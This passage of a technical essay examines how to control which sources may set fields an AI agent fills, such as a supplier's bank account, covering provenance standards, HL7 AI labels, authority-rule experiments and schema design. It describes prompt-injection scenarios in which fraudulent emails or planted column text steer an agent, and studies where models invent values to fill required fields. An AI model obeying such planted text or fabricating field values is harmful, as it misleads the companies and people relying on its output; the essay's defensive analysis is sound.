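Unstated preferences cause difficulty. If the employee asks the agent to "pay the paper supplier" and the register contains both Harlow Paper and Harlow Packaging, the agent should ask which one they mean. A field can also combine two tests. The payment terms might set the latest payment date, while the finance manager may prefer to pay earlier to get a discount. The finance department would then assign the deadline to the formula and the choice of an earlier date to the manager.

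### Unlisted fields, shared fields and disputes

Suppose an update to the accounting software adds a currency field. Nobody has assigned it, so S(f) is empty and no value can be admissible. This is the safe default, since accepting any value for an unassigned field makes mass assignment possible. But if the payment needs a currency, it can't go ahead until someone in the finance department assigns the field to an actor.

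A fixed default value also determines the field. A default of pounds, for example, would be wrong for an invoice in euros. The Kubernetes documentation warns of a similar problem with the field that sets how many copies of a program run. If a user gives up that field before the automatic scaler claims it, the server resets the number to one. On a busy website, traffic could then overwhelm the one remaining copy.

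An assignment can also disappear when a field's structure changes. In Kubernetes, a developer can redefine a group of settings that had a single manager so that each setting has its own. The server can't infer who should manage the separate settings, so another writer can change them without causing a conflict. A company that splits "bank account" into a sort code and an account number should therefore assign both before it starts using the new form.

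Sharing a field can mean that either party may set the value or that both must agree to it. Listing two sources in S(f) allows either one to set it. In Kubernetes, writers who set a field to the same value become joint managers, and a conflict occurs if one of them tries to change it. A payment is often clearer with two separately owned fields, one for the amount the supplier claims and another for the amount the company agrees to pay.

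An owner's value can still conflict with other evidence. Harlow Paper might bill for 40 boxes when the warehouse recorded only 36. A Kubernetes writer that meets a conflict can force its own value, give up its claim, or adopt the existing value and share the field. The Kubernetes documentation strongly recommends that automatic controllers always force changes to the objects they manage, because they may be unable to resolve the conflict. That would be poor advice for an agent that reads invoices and emails from strangers. The agent can describe the disagreement, so the host should hold the payment and send both figures to a person the finance department named in advance. That person can then follow the FDA's practice for corrections by entering a reason and keeping the old value in the log.

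### May a model draft the assignments?

A large company may have thousands of fields across its software, and a language model could quickly draft an assignment for each one. But an agent could then write the rules that restrict it, which Lee and Lee (2026) call the authorship hazard in *Subjects, Not Authors*. They study dataspaces, in which companies exchange data under machine-readable agreements. An agent might read one company's tables, draft a policy on who may see the data and propose a sensitivity class for each field. An outsider could plant an instruction in a column name or sample value to influence rules that will later apply to the outsider's own agents.

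Lee and Lee propose that an agent should be subject to rules but never able to make them binding. The agent may draft a rule, but a person reviews the draft and issues an approval that works once and only for that exact text. The agent can't publish anything itself. Lee and Lee acknowledge that review limits the agent's influence on what the person approves but doesn't eliminate it.

Lee and Lee also inspected four research systems in which language models generate material that could govern a dataspace. Two write data-use policies, one builds formal vocabularies for describing data, and one matches terms between such vocabularies. The developers of all four evaluated the quality of the output but included no step at which a person or a policy authorised it for use. The sample is small, and Lee and Lee read only the abstracts and evaluation sections for two of the systems. A prototype's developers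 may also reasonably leave authorisation to whoever deploys it. The inspection therefore suggests a gap in the research, but it does not show that companies are putting unchecked rules into use.

Lee and Lee found an exception in ActGov, a system outside that sample. A language model proposes policies for tool calls, and administrators confirm the policies. However, ActGov's developers don't specify how the confirmation works, and they omit it in a fully automated version.

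In the main experiment on the hazard, Lee and Lee made 90 separate edits to a sample agreement and compared which of 344,512 possible requests its rules allowed before and after each edit. Six edits changed only the sensitivity class of a field. One moved the consignee, the party receiving the goods, from a class for identities to a class for public trade facts. The policy's text stayed the same, but each of these edits let through 64 or 80 requests that the policy had previously blocked. A check that looked only for changes in the policy's text missed all six. Lee and Lee then required review for any change of class, which by design caught them all.

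The payment record has the same weakness. If a model relabels the bank account as a content field in its draft, the rules for protected fields stay in force but no longer cover the account. The company has to guard the list of protected fields as carefully as the rules.

Edits to the policy's text could also escape the check. Of the 69 edits that had an effect, the check passed 33 when Lee and Lee read its conditions narrowly. When they read the conditions more broadly, the check passed none of the 69 but also flagged all 15 edits that changed nothing. Lee and Lee constructed these edits to test the mechanism, so the results don't show how often a model would draft a harmful one. They also counted an edit as flagged when it went to review, without testing whether a reviewer would recognise the problem.

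Overloaded reviewers may approve drafts without reading them properly. In simulations where each reviewer handled 20 drafts per period, a central pool needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating companies. The burden depended heavily on how many drafts the companies submitted, and it would also depend on the kind of drafts. Lee and Lee estimate that if 99% were harmless and 2% of those changed a class, 2.8% of changes to existing rules would need closer review.

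These findings support separating drafting from approval, but they don't justify banning machine drafting. People who start with a blank list are likely to overlook fields, while a model can go through every schema, suggest an assignment for each field and flag those that fit none of the four tests. The software Fan and colleagues used to infer roles got 87% of them right, so a reviewer would have had to correct about one in eight. That is probably less work than writing them all, provided the reviewer actually looks for errors.

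The person who confirms the draft should come from the department that answers for the document. They should see what each change would do, because "Emails may now set the bank account" is easier to judge than a changed label. Reviewers can also concentrate on additions to the permitted sets, because removing a source from S(f) may block a legitimate value but can't make an inadmissible value admissible. Lee and Lee could not use this shortcut for sensitivity classes, because the same class can appear in both a permission and a prohibition.

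What the drafting model reads can also expose it to attack. Lee and Lee's agent needs to examine samples of a company's data, where an attacker could plant instructions. A model drafting assignments for a payment form can work from the schema and the finance department's written policies, without seeing any invoices or supplier emails. If an outside company wrote the schema's field descriptions, however, someone should check them before the model uses them.

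## What do provenance standards record about each value?

A list of permitted sources is useful only if the host can find out which sources determined a value. Before paying Harlow Paper, the host needs to check whether the account number came from the supplier register or the email. Several organisations publish standard formats for recording this history. The most general is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its terms.

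### The bank account in PROV

In PROV, an entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a database entry or a single number. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work. Agents include people, organisations and running software, so an AI agent is a PROV agent. Attribution links an entity to an agent that bears some responsibility for its existence.

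If the AI agent fills in Harlow Paper's bank account correctly, the history of that field in PROV's notation might be:

```
entity(register_entry)
entity(account, [prov:value="20417733"])
activity(fill_field)
agent(payment_agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(employee, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

used(fill_field, register_entry)
wasGeneratedBy(account, fill_field)
wasDerivedFrom(account, register_entry)
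wasAssociatedWith(fill_field, payment_agent)
wasAttributedTo(account, payment_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(payment_agent, employee)
```

The first five lines name everything involved. The next three record that the AI agent used the register entry to produce the account number. The last three record that the agent was responsible for the step and its result, and that it was working for the employee.

Attribution does not reliably show who may determine the value here. The record attributes the number to the AI agent, but the company's rule applies to the register entry the number came from, which is listed under `wasDerivedFrom`. The FDA similarly distinguishes the originator of a copied value from its source.

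PROV can record different histories for two identical values. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, a program gets the number 4 by counting the letters in "abcd", and another gets 4 by adding 3 and 1, so there are two entities with the same value. An account number from the email would therefore have its own record even if its digits matched the register's. Changing a value can also create a new entity, so if someone raises the amount after approval, the record can show that the approver signed the earlier amount.

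Deciding when one entity influenced another is difficult. A painter may mix a colour and never apply it to the canvas, so Moreau and Missier would not normally count the painting as derived from that paint. Similarly, an agent may read the email while preparing the payment without using anything from it. PROV has no test for telling these cases apart from real influence, so whoever writes the record must decide. A record that omits the email's influence is still valid PROV, even if the email did move the due date forward.

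### AI labels on health records

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, maintains FHIR, a format that hospitals and software companies use to exchange medical records. A FHIR record consists of resources, such as a test result or a care plan, and each resource has named fields, called elements. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes a short label and a longer Provenance record for marking data that AI has produced or changed. According to *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a project participant, FHIR's Provenance format derives from PROV.

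The label is a code, AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in `meta.security`, which is in the same place at the top of every resource, so software can find it without knowing the resource's type. HL7's *Requirements* makes the label compulsory on any resource that AI has influenced, even if the AI changed only one element. The label doesn't show which model was involved, how much it contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

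The software that creates the resource marks a single element by attaching AIAST to it as an inline label. It also adds a code at the top of the resource to signal that other software should look for inline labels. Inline labels are optional, so if a resource has AIAST at the top and no inline labels, AI may have written one element or all of them.

### A labelled diagnosis code

HL7's *DiagnosticReport with Inline AI Security Labels* applies both kinds of label to a blood culture report.

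| Part of the report | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole resource | The report | AIAST, and a code announcing inline labels |
| Test | Blood culture for bacteria | None |
| Status | Final | None |
| Written conclusion | Positive for *Staphylococcus aureus* | AIAST |
| Diagnosis code | 428763004, *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteraemia | AIAST |

The diagnosis code comes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and means that the bacterium is in the patient's blood. Other software can act on the code without anyone reading the written conclusion, so a hospital would probably want to protect this field. The label shows a doctor that AI was involved in the diagnosis specifically, but neither the label nor the "final" status shows whether a doctor confirmed the diagnosis.

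Another example in the guide, HL7's *Observation f206*, is a blood culture result with an AI confidence of 0.95. A laboratory could use that score to decide which results to check first, but it doesn't show whether the AI was allowed to determine the result.

### An AI author and a human verifier

An HL7 Provenance record can show who did what. It is an optional, separate resource that points to the data it describes. HL7's *Provenance for AI with Model-Card, input, and output* describes two outputs, the interpretation of a laboratory observation and a whole care plan. For the observation, the record gives the path `Observation.interpretation`, so it covers only that element, not the measurement.

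The record lists the AI system as author and a clinician as verifier. It also lists the patient summary and laboratory result given to the AI, the care plan template, and the prompt, with the clinician as its author. The example only demonstrates the format, since its prompt asks for "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. The record also lists a single verifier for both outputs, so a reader can't tell whether the clinician checked the interpretation as carefully as the care plan. A hospital that needed to know could write a separate record for each output.

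The roles can also be reversed. HL7's *Provenance AI Authored Element* covers the follow-up text for an appendix operation. Despite the title, it names a clinician as author and the AI as informant, which suggests that the AI supplied material and the clinician decided what to write. Both cases have the same AIAST label, but they differ in authority because the AI determined the value in one and only proposed it in the other.

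At least one company uses HL7's guide. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the notes of an August 2026 meeting, describes software that serves about ten doctors in two German practices. It transcribes speech, hides the patient's identity and has a language model suggest entries for the medical record. After a doctor approves a suggestion, the software saves it with a Provenance record. The transcript gets its own Provenance record because a separate AI produced it, and a mistake in the transcript could carry over into the medical entry. At the time, the guide had no instructions for such chains of AI systems, and its developers planned to declare them out of scope for this version.

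### The ballot version and the current build

HL7 put a version of the guide to a member ballot in January 2026 and has since changed it in ways that affect individual values.

| Feature | Ballot version | Current build |
|---|---|---|
| AIAST label | Optional | Compulsory on every resource that AI influenced |
| Meaning of a label at the top | AI influenced the whole resource | AI influenced at least part of it |
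| Top of the blood culture report | Only the code announcing inline labels | That code and AIAST |
| Label for human review | An experimental code for AI content that a clinician had reviewed and asserted | Removed |
| AI confidence | No dedicated place | An optional extension |

The change to the blood culture report lets a program that looks for AIAST only at the top of a resource find the AI's diagnosis, which it would have missed in the ballot version. One of the guide's developers argued at the August meeting that without a compulsory label, software would always have to search for Provenance records. The text still let developers choose between the two mechanisms then, so the requirement is recent.

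Removing the experimental codes made the label a more reliable sign of AI involvement, but it also made evidence of human approval harder to find. HL7's *Added Provenance Codes* included a code that would have shown a clinician's review in the label itself. In the current build, a reader has to find a Provenance record to learn about the review, and there may not be one.

The current build is version 1.0.0 of a standard for trial use. HL7 describes it as a continuous build, not an authorised publication, so its text can still change. In August the developers were working through ballot comments and aiming for a first trial-use release, and another ballot was possible.

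### Which standards can point to a single value?

PROV can describe any value that has been given an identifier, and Moreau and Missier's examples include a single table cell. HL7's guide can apply to a single element of a resource. Other well-known standards cover different units or record different facts about them.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard behind Content Credentials, which attach a signed history to an image, video or document. An entry in that history can mark the region that an edit changed, which in a text can be a range of characters. An entry could therefore mark the account number in a payment document as edited by an AI tool. However, the range gives only the number's position, so other software would still have to work out that the text there is a bank account number.

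In XBRL, a language for financial reports, a company tags each figure with its meaning, such as revenue, and with the business, period and currency it refers to. Software can then pick one figure out of a long annual report and compare it with the same figure from another company. But the standard tags don't show which employee, ledger or program determined the figure. A rule about authority could use the tags as dependable field names, and a PROV record could supply each figure's history.

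The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, developed provenance standards for datasets, including AI training data. OASIS, a standards body, has taken up that work. These standards describe where a dataset came from, who issued it and how others may use it. They could show that the finance department maintains the supplier register, but not who entered Harlow Paper's account number in it.

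| Standard | Smallest unit it can describe | Can it record who or what determined one value? |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | Anything with an identifier, including one value | Yes |
| AI Transparency on FHIR | One element of a resource | Yes, in an optional Provenance record |
| C2PA | A region of a file, including a range of text | Partly, as the history of an edit to that region |
| XBRL | One reported fact | No, only what the fact means |
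| Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS | A dataset | No |

### Who did determine a value and who may

If the AI agent took Harlow Paper's account number from the email, `email` would replace `register_entry` wherever it appears in the PROV record above. The new record would be valid and accurate, and it would describe a payment to a fraudster. Nothing in it would mark the email as the wrong source, because PROV records D(v), the sources that determined the value, but not S(f), the sources that the company's rule allows to determine it.

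Moreau and Missier explain that relations in PROV, the W3C provenance standard, have past-tense names because they express what happened, "as opposed to what may or will happen". A companion standard has rules for detecting impossible histories, such as an activity that used a document before the document existed, but these rules don't check whether an activity was permitted.

Delegation is the part of PROV that comes closest to recording authority. Moreau and Missier define it as assigning authority and responsibility to an agent for a particular activity. In the payment record, the delegation line shows that the AI agent acted for the employee, but not which fields the employee let the agent determine or whether the employee had the right to determine them. In Moreau and Missier's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of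 them bear some responsibility, but the record doesn't specify how much each bears.

HL7's labels have the same limit. The diagnosis code would carry AIAST whether the hospital lets AI assign such codes or forbids it. The Provenance example includes a link to a policy, whose address ends in "ai-authorized-CDS", where "CDS" apparently stands for clinical decision support. The link is a convenient way to identify a rule, but it doesn't make software read the policy or compare the record with it.

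HL7 leaves this gap deliberately. Its scope excludes endorsing the data and governing what organisations must report, and one of the guide's developers told the August meeting that it takes no position on where AI is appropriate. This is sensible for an international standard, because hospitals can share a format for naming who verified a diagnosis, but each has to decide which of its doctors may verify one.

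### Turning a record into a check

The host can use a provenance record to enforce a rule if it reads the record before the value takes effect. For each protected field, it would:

1. Look up the permitted sources, S(f), and any approval the field needs.
2. Find the provenance record for the exact value, and stop if there isn't one.
3. Compare the sources in the record with S(f), and stop if any source is missing from the permitted set.
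4. Confirm that any required approver is on the company's list and approved this version of the value.
5. Save the value or carry out the action.

A hospital could allow an AI to write a patient's diagnosis code only if the doctor responsible for that patient verifies it. A FHIR Provenance record can already hold the path to the code, its author and its verifier. The hospital would have to add the rule and a list of which doctor is responsible for each patient.

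It would also have to make the record compulsory for that field. HL7 warns that software should not treat a missing Provenance record as evidence that AI was uninvolved. A check needs the stricter rule in the second step, because otherwise an agent could avoid the check by writing no record.

The record also has to be trustworthy. HL7 treats its labels as declarations by the system that produced the data, and it leaves detecting undeclared AI use out of scope. If the model writes its own provenance, an instruction in the email could cause it to name the register as the source of the fraudster's number. The host should therefore write the record from the data it passed between programs. PROV can also record who wrote a provenance record and when. A digital signature can reveal later tampering, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was signed.

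The company also has to decide how far back to trace a value. Harlow Paper's entry in the register may come from an email that a clerk confirmed by telephone last year. If the host traced the number all the way back, it would find that email and reject a correct number. The host can safely stop at the register, provided the company has also assigned the register's fields to actors.

### When a record and an audit are enough

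Some organisations may not need a check before every action. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a post on the same blog, explains that if a model or prompt turns out to give unsafe recommendations, a hospital can use the records to find and re-examine the affected data. An advance check on authority could not have caught this problem, because the model may have had permission to suggest those values, and a doctor may have approved them, before anyone knew about the fault.

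Records also interrupt less work than checks do. A check with a badly written rule can block a legitimate payment or delay a treatment, while an incomplete record causes trouble only when someone needs it. PACT's checks, for example, reduced the number of tasks that agents completed on AgentDojo. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, a company may reasonably let the work continue and review it later.

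Moreau and Missier give the example of a record that W3C could keep of its own publishing process, so that auditors can check whether staff followed the procedure. Each working draft needs a publication request, and the first version of a document also needs approval from W3C's director. The record links the drafts to these requests and to the publication policy. If an auditor finds that someone skipped a step, W3C can correct the problem, and a draft published too early has probably done little harm.

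Even an audit requires the policy as well as the record. An audit applies the rule later, so its usefulness depends on what can go wrong in the meantime and whether anyone reads the records. The prospect of an audit gives employees a reason to follow the rules, but it doesn't deter a stranger who sends a fraudulent email.

The fields of one payment can therefore need different treatment. If the agent gets Harlow Paper's due date wrong by two days, the company may lose a little interest or owe a small late fee, and a monthly review could detect repeated errors. If it gets the bank account wrong, the money may be gone before the auditor reviews the record.

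## Can a model be told which fields to leave alone?

The easiest way to enforce the rules for a payment record is to write them into the model's instructions. The company could state that only the supplier register may determine the bank account, and that the model must ignore account numbers in emails. This takes a few minutes and requires no new software. But the model still reads the email and writes the account number, so the rule depends on the model following it.

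### The provenance audit

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, measured how well models follow such rules. They built 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next tool call, given eight pieces of context such as the user's request, a database result, an old memory or a note from outside. They scored the choice of tool and two of its arguments separately, which gave 1,350 decisions.

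In the main test, the prompt included an authority rule under which current user requests, trusted current records and explicit policies could settle a decision, but outside notes and stale records could not. The researchers then added one statement to the context and ran the task twice, changing only the label that gave the statement's source. In one task, the right action was to exchange an item, and the added statement was "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". They labelled it trusted and current in one run and untrusted and external in the other.

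Across five open-weight models, switching a statement's label from trusted to untrusted changed 5.4% of decisions when the statement competed with the right answer and 1.7% when it supported that answer. With competing statements, the switch corrected 4.0% of decisions and introduced errors in 1.2%, so the label has some of its intended effect. But adding a competing statement from a source that the rule excluded still raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%.

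The researchers also ran the test without the authority rule. The table gives the error rates when the competing statement carried the untrusted label.

| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27.2% | 28.1% |
| All five | 14.9% | 9.5% |

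The rule is clearly worth including, at least for Mistral, but a company couldn't predict the benefit from a model's size. The rule also cut errors when the competing statement carried the trusted label, from 15.9% to 12.2%, while the share of decisions that depended on the label barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.4%. Much of the gain, though useful, therefore seems to come from models keeping their first answer regardless of who contradicts it, rather than from respecting authority.

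### The right value from the wrong source

Another of Liao and colleagues' tests is closer to the Harlow Paper problem. They removed a piece of authorised evidence for a decision, and two of the models then got 59% of decisions wrong. Restoring the evidence as a trusted record cut the errors to 6.1%. Putting the same words in an external note with no authority to settle the matter cut them to 7.7%. The models gave the same answer with the note as with the record in 97% of pairs. When nothing better was available, they took the value from the unauthorised note almost as readily as from the record, and an ordinary benchmark would count those answers as correct.

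The researchers then told the models not to use external material as evidence, even when it supported a plausible value. They measured how much each version of the evidence raised the log-odds the models gave the right answer. The external note had 97.3% of the trusted record's effect without the instruction and 94.5% with it.

This dependence can stay hidden until a record goes missing. In one task, a traveller had authorised two bags and an old preference listed four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the authorisation, the model chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. An agent could therefore pay the right account for months, then pay the emailed one when the register fails to respond.

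These rates come from tasks that deliberately mix good and bad sources, so they don't predict how often an agent would go wrong in real use. The models tested are also small or old compared with the best current ones. But they had more help than a model usually gets, because each statement had an accurate label right beside it. In real use a label may be false, since a fraudster can type "trusted and current" into an email.

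*PolicyGuide* found a similar limit with procedures, using the stronger GPT 5.4. The researchers gave an agent 40 telecom support tasks and counted those it completed correctly on all four attempts. It completed 25% with the ordinary policy and 32.5% when they added a step-by-step workflow to its instructions. It completed 67.5% when a separate checking model followed the workflow and ordinary code kept track of progress. On retail tasks, adding the workflow to the instructions reduced the score from 57.5% to 35%. The external version also gave the agent reminders at every turn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking the rules out of the prompt.

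### What structured output guarantees

Since instructions are unreliable, developers often rely on the schema. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the feature ensures that a response includes every required field, that each value has the right type, and that a field with a list of permitted options contains one of them. Developers can also require a date format, a maximum value for a number, or a pattern of characters. These guarantees don't apply if the model refuses or the response hits a length limit.

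A fraudster's account number can still meet the rules on type and pattern. A list of options gives the host more control. If the host lists "awaiting approval" as the only option for the approval state, the model can't write "approved". If the host lists every account in the register, the model can't write the emailed number, but it can still pick Harlow Packaging's account.

The schema can also cause a model to fill a field it should leave alone. OpenAI makes developers mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each one. A developer can allow an empty value, null, but only field by field. OpenAI warns that because the model always tries to fit the schema, it may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema.

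*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models by asking about the public reaction to a social media post. The models could see that the post had 12,400 likes but couldn't see any replies, so they could only invent a description of people's opinions. Only the answer format changed. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 trials when it had to fill a required field. When each field also allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, it never invented one.

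Nine of the 13 models were open-weight, and that option helped them much less. Eight still invented an answer in at least 92% of trials, and the ninth did so in 60%. In another test, software restricted five of these models to text that the schema allowed, which included "insufficient evidence" or null in every field. In about 200 trials, they never used either for the three fields that described the reaction.

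Usman also added an instruction not to infer public sentiment. In an earlier version of the test with prose answers, this instruction had cut invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models, although each had only ten trials. Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8, mostly avoided inventing a reaction by breaking the format and explaining the problem in prose. That is honest, but software expecting a form would treat it as a failure.

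The type of field mattered too. Given a support ticket for an untranscribed call, GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from the list in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available. Protected fields are mostly numbers, codes and choices from a list, so a model can't write such a note in them. If the register has no account for Harlow Paper and the schema requires one, the obvious value to enter is the number from the email.

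### Arguments the model never sees

The host can avoid this by not having the model fill in the field. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments the developers already know. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should have no argument for the order number, and code should supply it.

LangChain makes a widely used toolkit for building agents. Its guide *How to pass run time values to tools* shows how to hide an argument from the model, using a small program that stores users' favourite pets. The tool for saving pets needs a list of animals and a user ID. The developer marks the ID as injected, and the toolkit then produces a full schema for the program, with both arguments, and a schema for the model that lists only the animals. When a user mentions cats and parrots, the model writes a call containing only those two animals.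 The host copies the call, adds the logged-in user's ID, and runs the tool. Because the host adds the ID last, it would overwrite any ID the model had made up.

The same approach could cover most of the payment record. For example, the employee could select Harlow Paper and its November invoice on screen, and the model could be given a payment tool whose only argument is the note.

| Field | How the host fills it | What the model can still affect |
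|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Takes the employee's selection | Nothing |
| Bank account | Looks up the register entry for that supplier | Nothing |
| Amount | Copies it from the invoice data and checks the purchase order limit | Nothing, unless it has to read the figure from a scan |
| Due date | Calculates it from the invoice date and the payment terms | Nothing, unless it has to read the date from a scan |
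| Approval state | Writes the constant "awaiting approval" | Nothing |
| Explanatory note | Inserts the model's text | All of it |

With this arrangement, no wording in the email can change the bank account number through the model. The host never takes an account number from the model, so it doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction to leave that field alone. The company can also replace the model without testing whether the new one follows that instruction.

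The protection weakens if the employee types the request instead of using a menu, because the model may then choose the supplier and therefore the account. The host could show the employee the matching entry and ask for confirmation before looking up the account number.

Hiding an argument also doesn't control whether the model calls the tool. One of LangChain's example tools deletes a user's list of pets, and its only argument is the injected user ID. The model can't delete another user's list, but it can delete this user's list at the wrong time, so the company still needs a rule about when the agent may use the tool.

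Some commercial products offer this choice as a setting. Alation's *Configuring Tools* calls the source of each argument "the single most important choice when configuring a tool". In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a developer can either let AI fill an input or enter a custom value. AI is the default, according to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, so the model fills any input that nobody has considered. In the payment record, by contrast, an unassigned field accepts no value.

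### Rasa's suitability record

Injection protects single tool calls, but an agent may also have to produce a whole document. In *Rasa document generation from source records*, Rivera builds a suitability record for a fictional financial adviser using software from Rasa, a company that makes tools for AI assistants. The record explains why an investment suits a client.

Rivera starts with a version in ordinary prose. In it, the portfolio's value is about £486,000, where the record has £486,210.44. The share in property funds is about 12%, although the agent never received a source for that holding. The charge of 0.62% is correct. A reader can't tell these cases apart, and asking the model for footnotes would not help much, because it could get those wrong too.

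In the design Rivera describes in *Source fields for Rasa document generation*, the model doesn't write any of the document. A developer first lists every field as either sourced or negotiated. A sourced field, such as the portfolio's value, takes its content from a record, and the model can never set it. A negotiated field holds a choice that no record can supply, such as whether to address the document to the client, the adviser or both. The model can set this field during the conversation, but only to one of the options the developer has listed. If the developer forgets to list any, the model can't set the field at all.

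The model can still work out that "her risk score" refers to a particular field, read a value back to the adviser, or explain why a field is empty. It can also discuss whether to use the July or the August valuation. Whoever chooses the month determines the figure, so the adviser should make that choice and the host should record it.

The program stores each sourced value and its citation together as one type of object. The citation names the file, record and field the value came from. Software rejects a citation to any file outside a fixed list. The developer also states what each file is authoritative for. The custodian, which holds the investments, is the authority for valuations and charges, and the client's questionnaire is the authority for objectives and attitude to risk. Rivera notes in *Grounded Fields* that the most common mistake is citing a figure to a file that happens to contain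 a similar number for another reason. A fixed list wouldn't catch this, because both the right file and the wrong one are on it. The host would also have to check that the file is the authority for that field, as the permitted set S(f) requires.

If a field has no source, the program prints a dash. It doesn't print a zero, which readers could mistake for a figure, or look for the nearest match. Rivera reasons that somebody will notice a dash and fix it that afternoon, while a plausible wrong number may go unnoticed until it matters. The program copies the approved wording of standard legal warnings exactly, since a model's summary might change the meaning.

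### Why a later check is weaker

A developer could instead let the program build the document from plain values, then run a validator to confirm that each value has a source. The validator checks only the fields on its list. If someone adds a field for performance fees next year and forgets to update the validator, a document with an unsourced fee will still pass, and a client will receive a made-up number. In Rivera's design, the same lapse leaves the field blank.

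The guarantee depends on how strictly the code enforces it. Rivera's example is in Python, which doesn't check declared types while a program runs. The short class in the example would accept an empty citation unless other code rejected it.

A citation can also become out of date. In Rivera's test, the custodian changes the valuation from £486,210.44 to £911,000 after the program has stored the first figure. The program compares the two figures before producing the document and, because they differ, produces nothing. Later checks are therefore still useful, but this one compares a known value with a known record, so it doesn't have to infer where a figure in finished text came from.

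Most of the tutorial runs without a model, and its client and records are fictional. It shows that the code can keep a model's figures out of a document, but not how well advisers would work with it. The design also doesn't allow for model-written prose, so it suits a form better than a report.

### Microsoft's shift summaries

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns the log of an industrial work shift into a summary for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The first version gave the model the whole log and asked it to write the whole summary in JSON, a common text format for data. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. Some sections had lost their fields and others held empty lists, so the next crew could have read a summary with no pending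 tasks when there were some.

The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the log, which took only hours. More than half the fields had a direct source, including times, entry numbers, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. The team classed these as deterministic, meaning only code could fill them. It assigned the rest to the model because they needed interpretation, such as deciding what kind of event had occurred or whether a fault was still active.

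The new system works in four passes:

1. Code copies the deterministic fields from the log and puts the events in order.
2. The model decides which section each entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation. Each answer carries the entry's number.
3. Code builds the summary from the original entries and adds the model's answers. If the model has returned a different severity, for example, the code keeps the original and logs the attempt.
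4. The model links the conclusions in the finished summary to entries in the log and gives its confidence in each link.

The third pass works on a document much as injection works on a tool call. The model can propose a new severity level, but the code that fills the field never reads it. The model can still put an entry in the wrong section or leave it out, so copying each value correctly doesn't guarantee a correct summary. Microsoft describes the fourth pass as the least tested.

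The first version of this system met the requirements for 47% of the logs. All the failures came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, leaving sections empty. The team changed the code to add an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. That raised the figure to 73% and then to 100%, and the result held when the team switched to another model. A schema that required at least one item in each list might have achieved the same score, but Usman's results suggest that many models would have invented the item.

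The evidence is thin, since the team used 15 synthetic logs and didn't ask industry experts to confirm the classification. The 100% figure measures whether each section had content, not whether the model's judgments were right. The more reliable result is that the deterministic fields matched the log in every test, which follows from how the code builds them.

Microsoft also asks only whether each field's value exists in the input, not whether its source has the authority to set it. The fraudster's account number does exist in the input. This gap matters less for a shift log, where the operators are the proper source for almost everything. But a payment agent has to settle which source may fill the field before any code copies from that source.

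### Review of low-confidence fields

Some values, such as the amount on a scanned invoice, exist only in documents that code can't read reliably. A common solution is to let a model extract these values and have a person check the doubtful ones. IBM offers this in watsonx Orchestrate's document extractor. The developer sets a minimum confidence and lists the fields that need review. A review window opens only if confidence in a listed field falls below the minimum and someone started the process from a chat session. The feature is off by default.

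These conditions make sense for catching misread characters, but they do little to control who may set a value. A crisp PDF letter from the fraudster would get a high score, so the window would stay closed even if the bank account is on the review list, while a smudged but genuine invoice would open it. An agent that handles invoices overnight, with no chat session, would never open it.

Raising the minimum confidence would send more values to a reviewer, but the reviewer might compare the extracted number only with the letter, see that the digits match, and confirm them. To catch the fraud, the reviewer also needs to see the number in the register. The host should therefore open a review whenever a protected field's value comes from outside its permitted set, whatever the confidence, and show the reviewer which source was supposed to supply it.

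IBM gives no figures on how often people using its review window notice a wrong value that is already in the box, and neither Microsoft's project nor Rivera's tutorial tested this. A company can measure the rate by planting known errors among the values it sends for review. Until it does, it has little reason to rely on a "confirm" click to protect the bank account, especially when the host could look the number up.

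## How can software track which sources influenced a value?

When the host looks up Harlow Paper's account number itself, the number's source is clear. The source is harder to establish once a value has passed through several tools, a saved file or a model. Information-flow control tracks sources by attaching a label to each piece of data. The software derives a new value's label from the labels of its inputs, and checks that label before the value reaches a sensitive field.

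### Lattices, integrity and owners

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The labels form an ordered set called a lattice. If a ⊑ b, data labeled a may flow to a place labeled b. Any two labels have a join, written a ⊔ b, which is the lowest label at or above both. A value computed from two inputs takes the join of their labels, so it carries the restrictions on both.

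A secrecy label can list the people who may read a document. Costa and colleagues give an example in which A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text that combines the two.

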